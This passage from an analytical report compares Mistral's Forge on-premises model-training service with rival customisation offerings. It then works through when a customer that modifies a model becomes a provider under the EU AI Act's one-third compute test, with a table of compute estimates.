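The first claim is mostly right about closed models. OpenAI, Amazon and Google don't hand over the weights of GPT, Nova or Gemini, so customers have to tune them on machines that those companies control. However, Google lets customers run Gemini inside their own data centres through its Distributed Cloud product. In December 2025, Amazon announced AI Factories, computing systems that it operates on a customer's site, but it didn't say that Nova Forge would run on them.

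The best counterexample comes from HTX, one of Mistral's own customers. HTX says that under the contract that started Phoenix, Microsoft was to fine-tune its small Phi-4-multimodal model with the agency and integrate training frameworks into the agency's own platform and infrastructure. This was a plan rather than a reported result, and the model was much smaller than Phoenix, but it shows that Microsoft was willing to bring training to a customer. Microsoft also uses Mistral's own models to compete for the same buyers, offering Large 4 through its Foundry service to governments and companies that need control over where their data goes (Microsoft, 2026).

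The criticism that customization is shallow applies to OpenAI's standard fine-tuning service, which has no continued pre-training, but not to Nova Forge, which gives customers access to earlier stages of training than most will ever need. It also doesn't apply to training on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where customers can train an open model in any way they like but have to supply the expertise.

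Through Forge, Mistral offers deep training on the customer's own premises, supplies both the base model and the scientists, and has let at least one customer keep the weights. None of the rival services in the table offers this whole combination as a standard product. A company with a capable team could assemble most of it from an open-weight model and free software, so it would need to weigh Forge's fee against its own engineers' time.

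### When the customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

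The customer often can't know how much computing that was. If it can't estimate the figure either, a fixed threshold applies:

- one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model
- one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models

The Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data as well as the computing used for training. The table compares the projects discussed earlier with the lower threshold. The fine-tuning example assumes 600 tokens per pair and two passes over the data.

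| Project | Operations | Compared with 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a dense 24-billion-weight model on 5,000 translated routines | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ | about 1/39,000 |
| Continuing the training of Small 4 on the manufacturer's archive | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | about 1/230 |
| Writing 142 billion synthetic tokens and training an 8-billion-weight model on them | 2.7 × 10²² | four-fifths |
| Phoenix's continued pre-training | 9.2 × 10²³ | 28 times |

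A light fine-tune is so far below the threshold that no plausible error in the estimate would put it over. The manufacturer could repeat its continued pre-training run 200 times and still be under it. The synthetic-text project comes close to the threshold, and three-quarters of its computing goes into generating the text.

Phoenix is harder to classify. If it is a dense model with 123 billion weights, its training took 6 × 123 billion × 1.25 trillion, or 9.2 × 10²³ operations. That is more than a third of the original training if Medium 3.1 took less than 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which means fewer than about 3.75 trillion tokens. Mistral hasn't published the token count. It classifies Medium 3.1 as a general-purpose AI model without mentioning systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, and this suggests an upper limit of about 13.5 trillion tokens. Developers of recent models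 have generally used many trillions of tokens, so Phoenix probably stayed below one third. If the fixed threshold for ordinary models applied instead, the same run would be far above it.

A European customer planning a run of this size should therefore ask Mistral how much compute was used to train the base model, since whether the customer becomes a provider could depend on that figure. HTX doesn't have this problem as long as it uses Phoenix only in Singapore.

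The one-third test doesn't apply to training from scratch, because there is no original model. The Commission's guidelines instead treat a text-generating model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Training the 7-billion-weight model described earlier would take 5.9 × 10²¹ operations at 20 tokens per weight, which is well below the threshold, but about 5.6 × 10²³ at Llama 3's ratio, which is above it.

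A customer who becomes a provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modified model, these duties cover only the modification. Purely internal use may not count as putting a model on the market if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The manufacturer's internal translation tool might meet these conditions, but a fault-diagnosis model that it ships inside its presses would not.

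Mistral's on-premises terms incorporate separate terms on responsibilities under AI laws, and its September 2026 terms add responsibilities for custom models. Such clauses can settle who prepares the documents, but a contract can't change which party the Act treats as the provider. The Commission described its thresholds as indicative and expects to revise them as the technology changes. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act dealt mainly with high-risk systems and left the one-third test unchanged. Because that test is in guidelines, not the Act, the Commission can change it without new legislation, so a customer should check the current version before a large training run.
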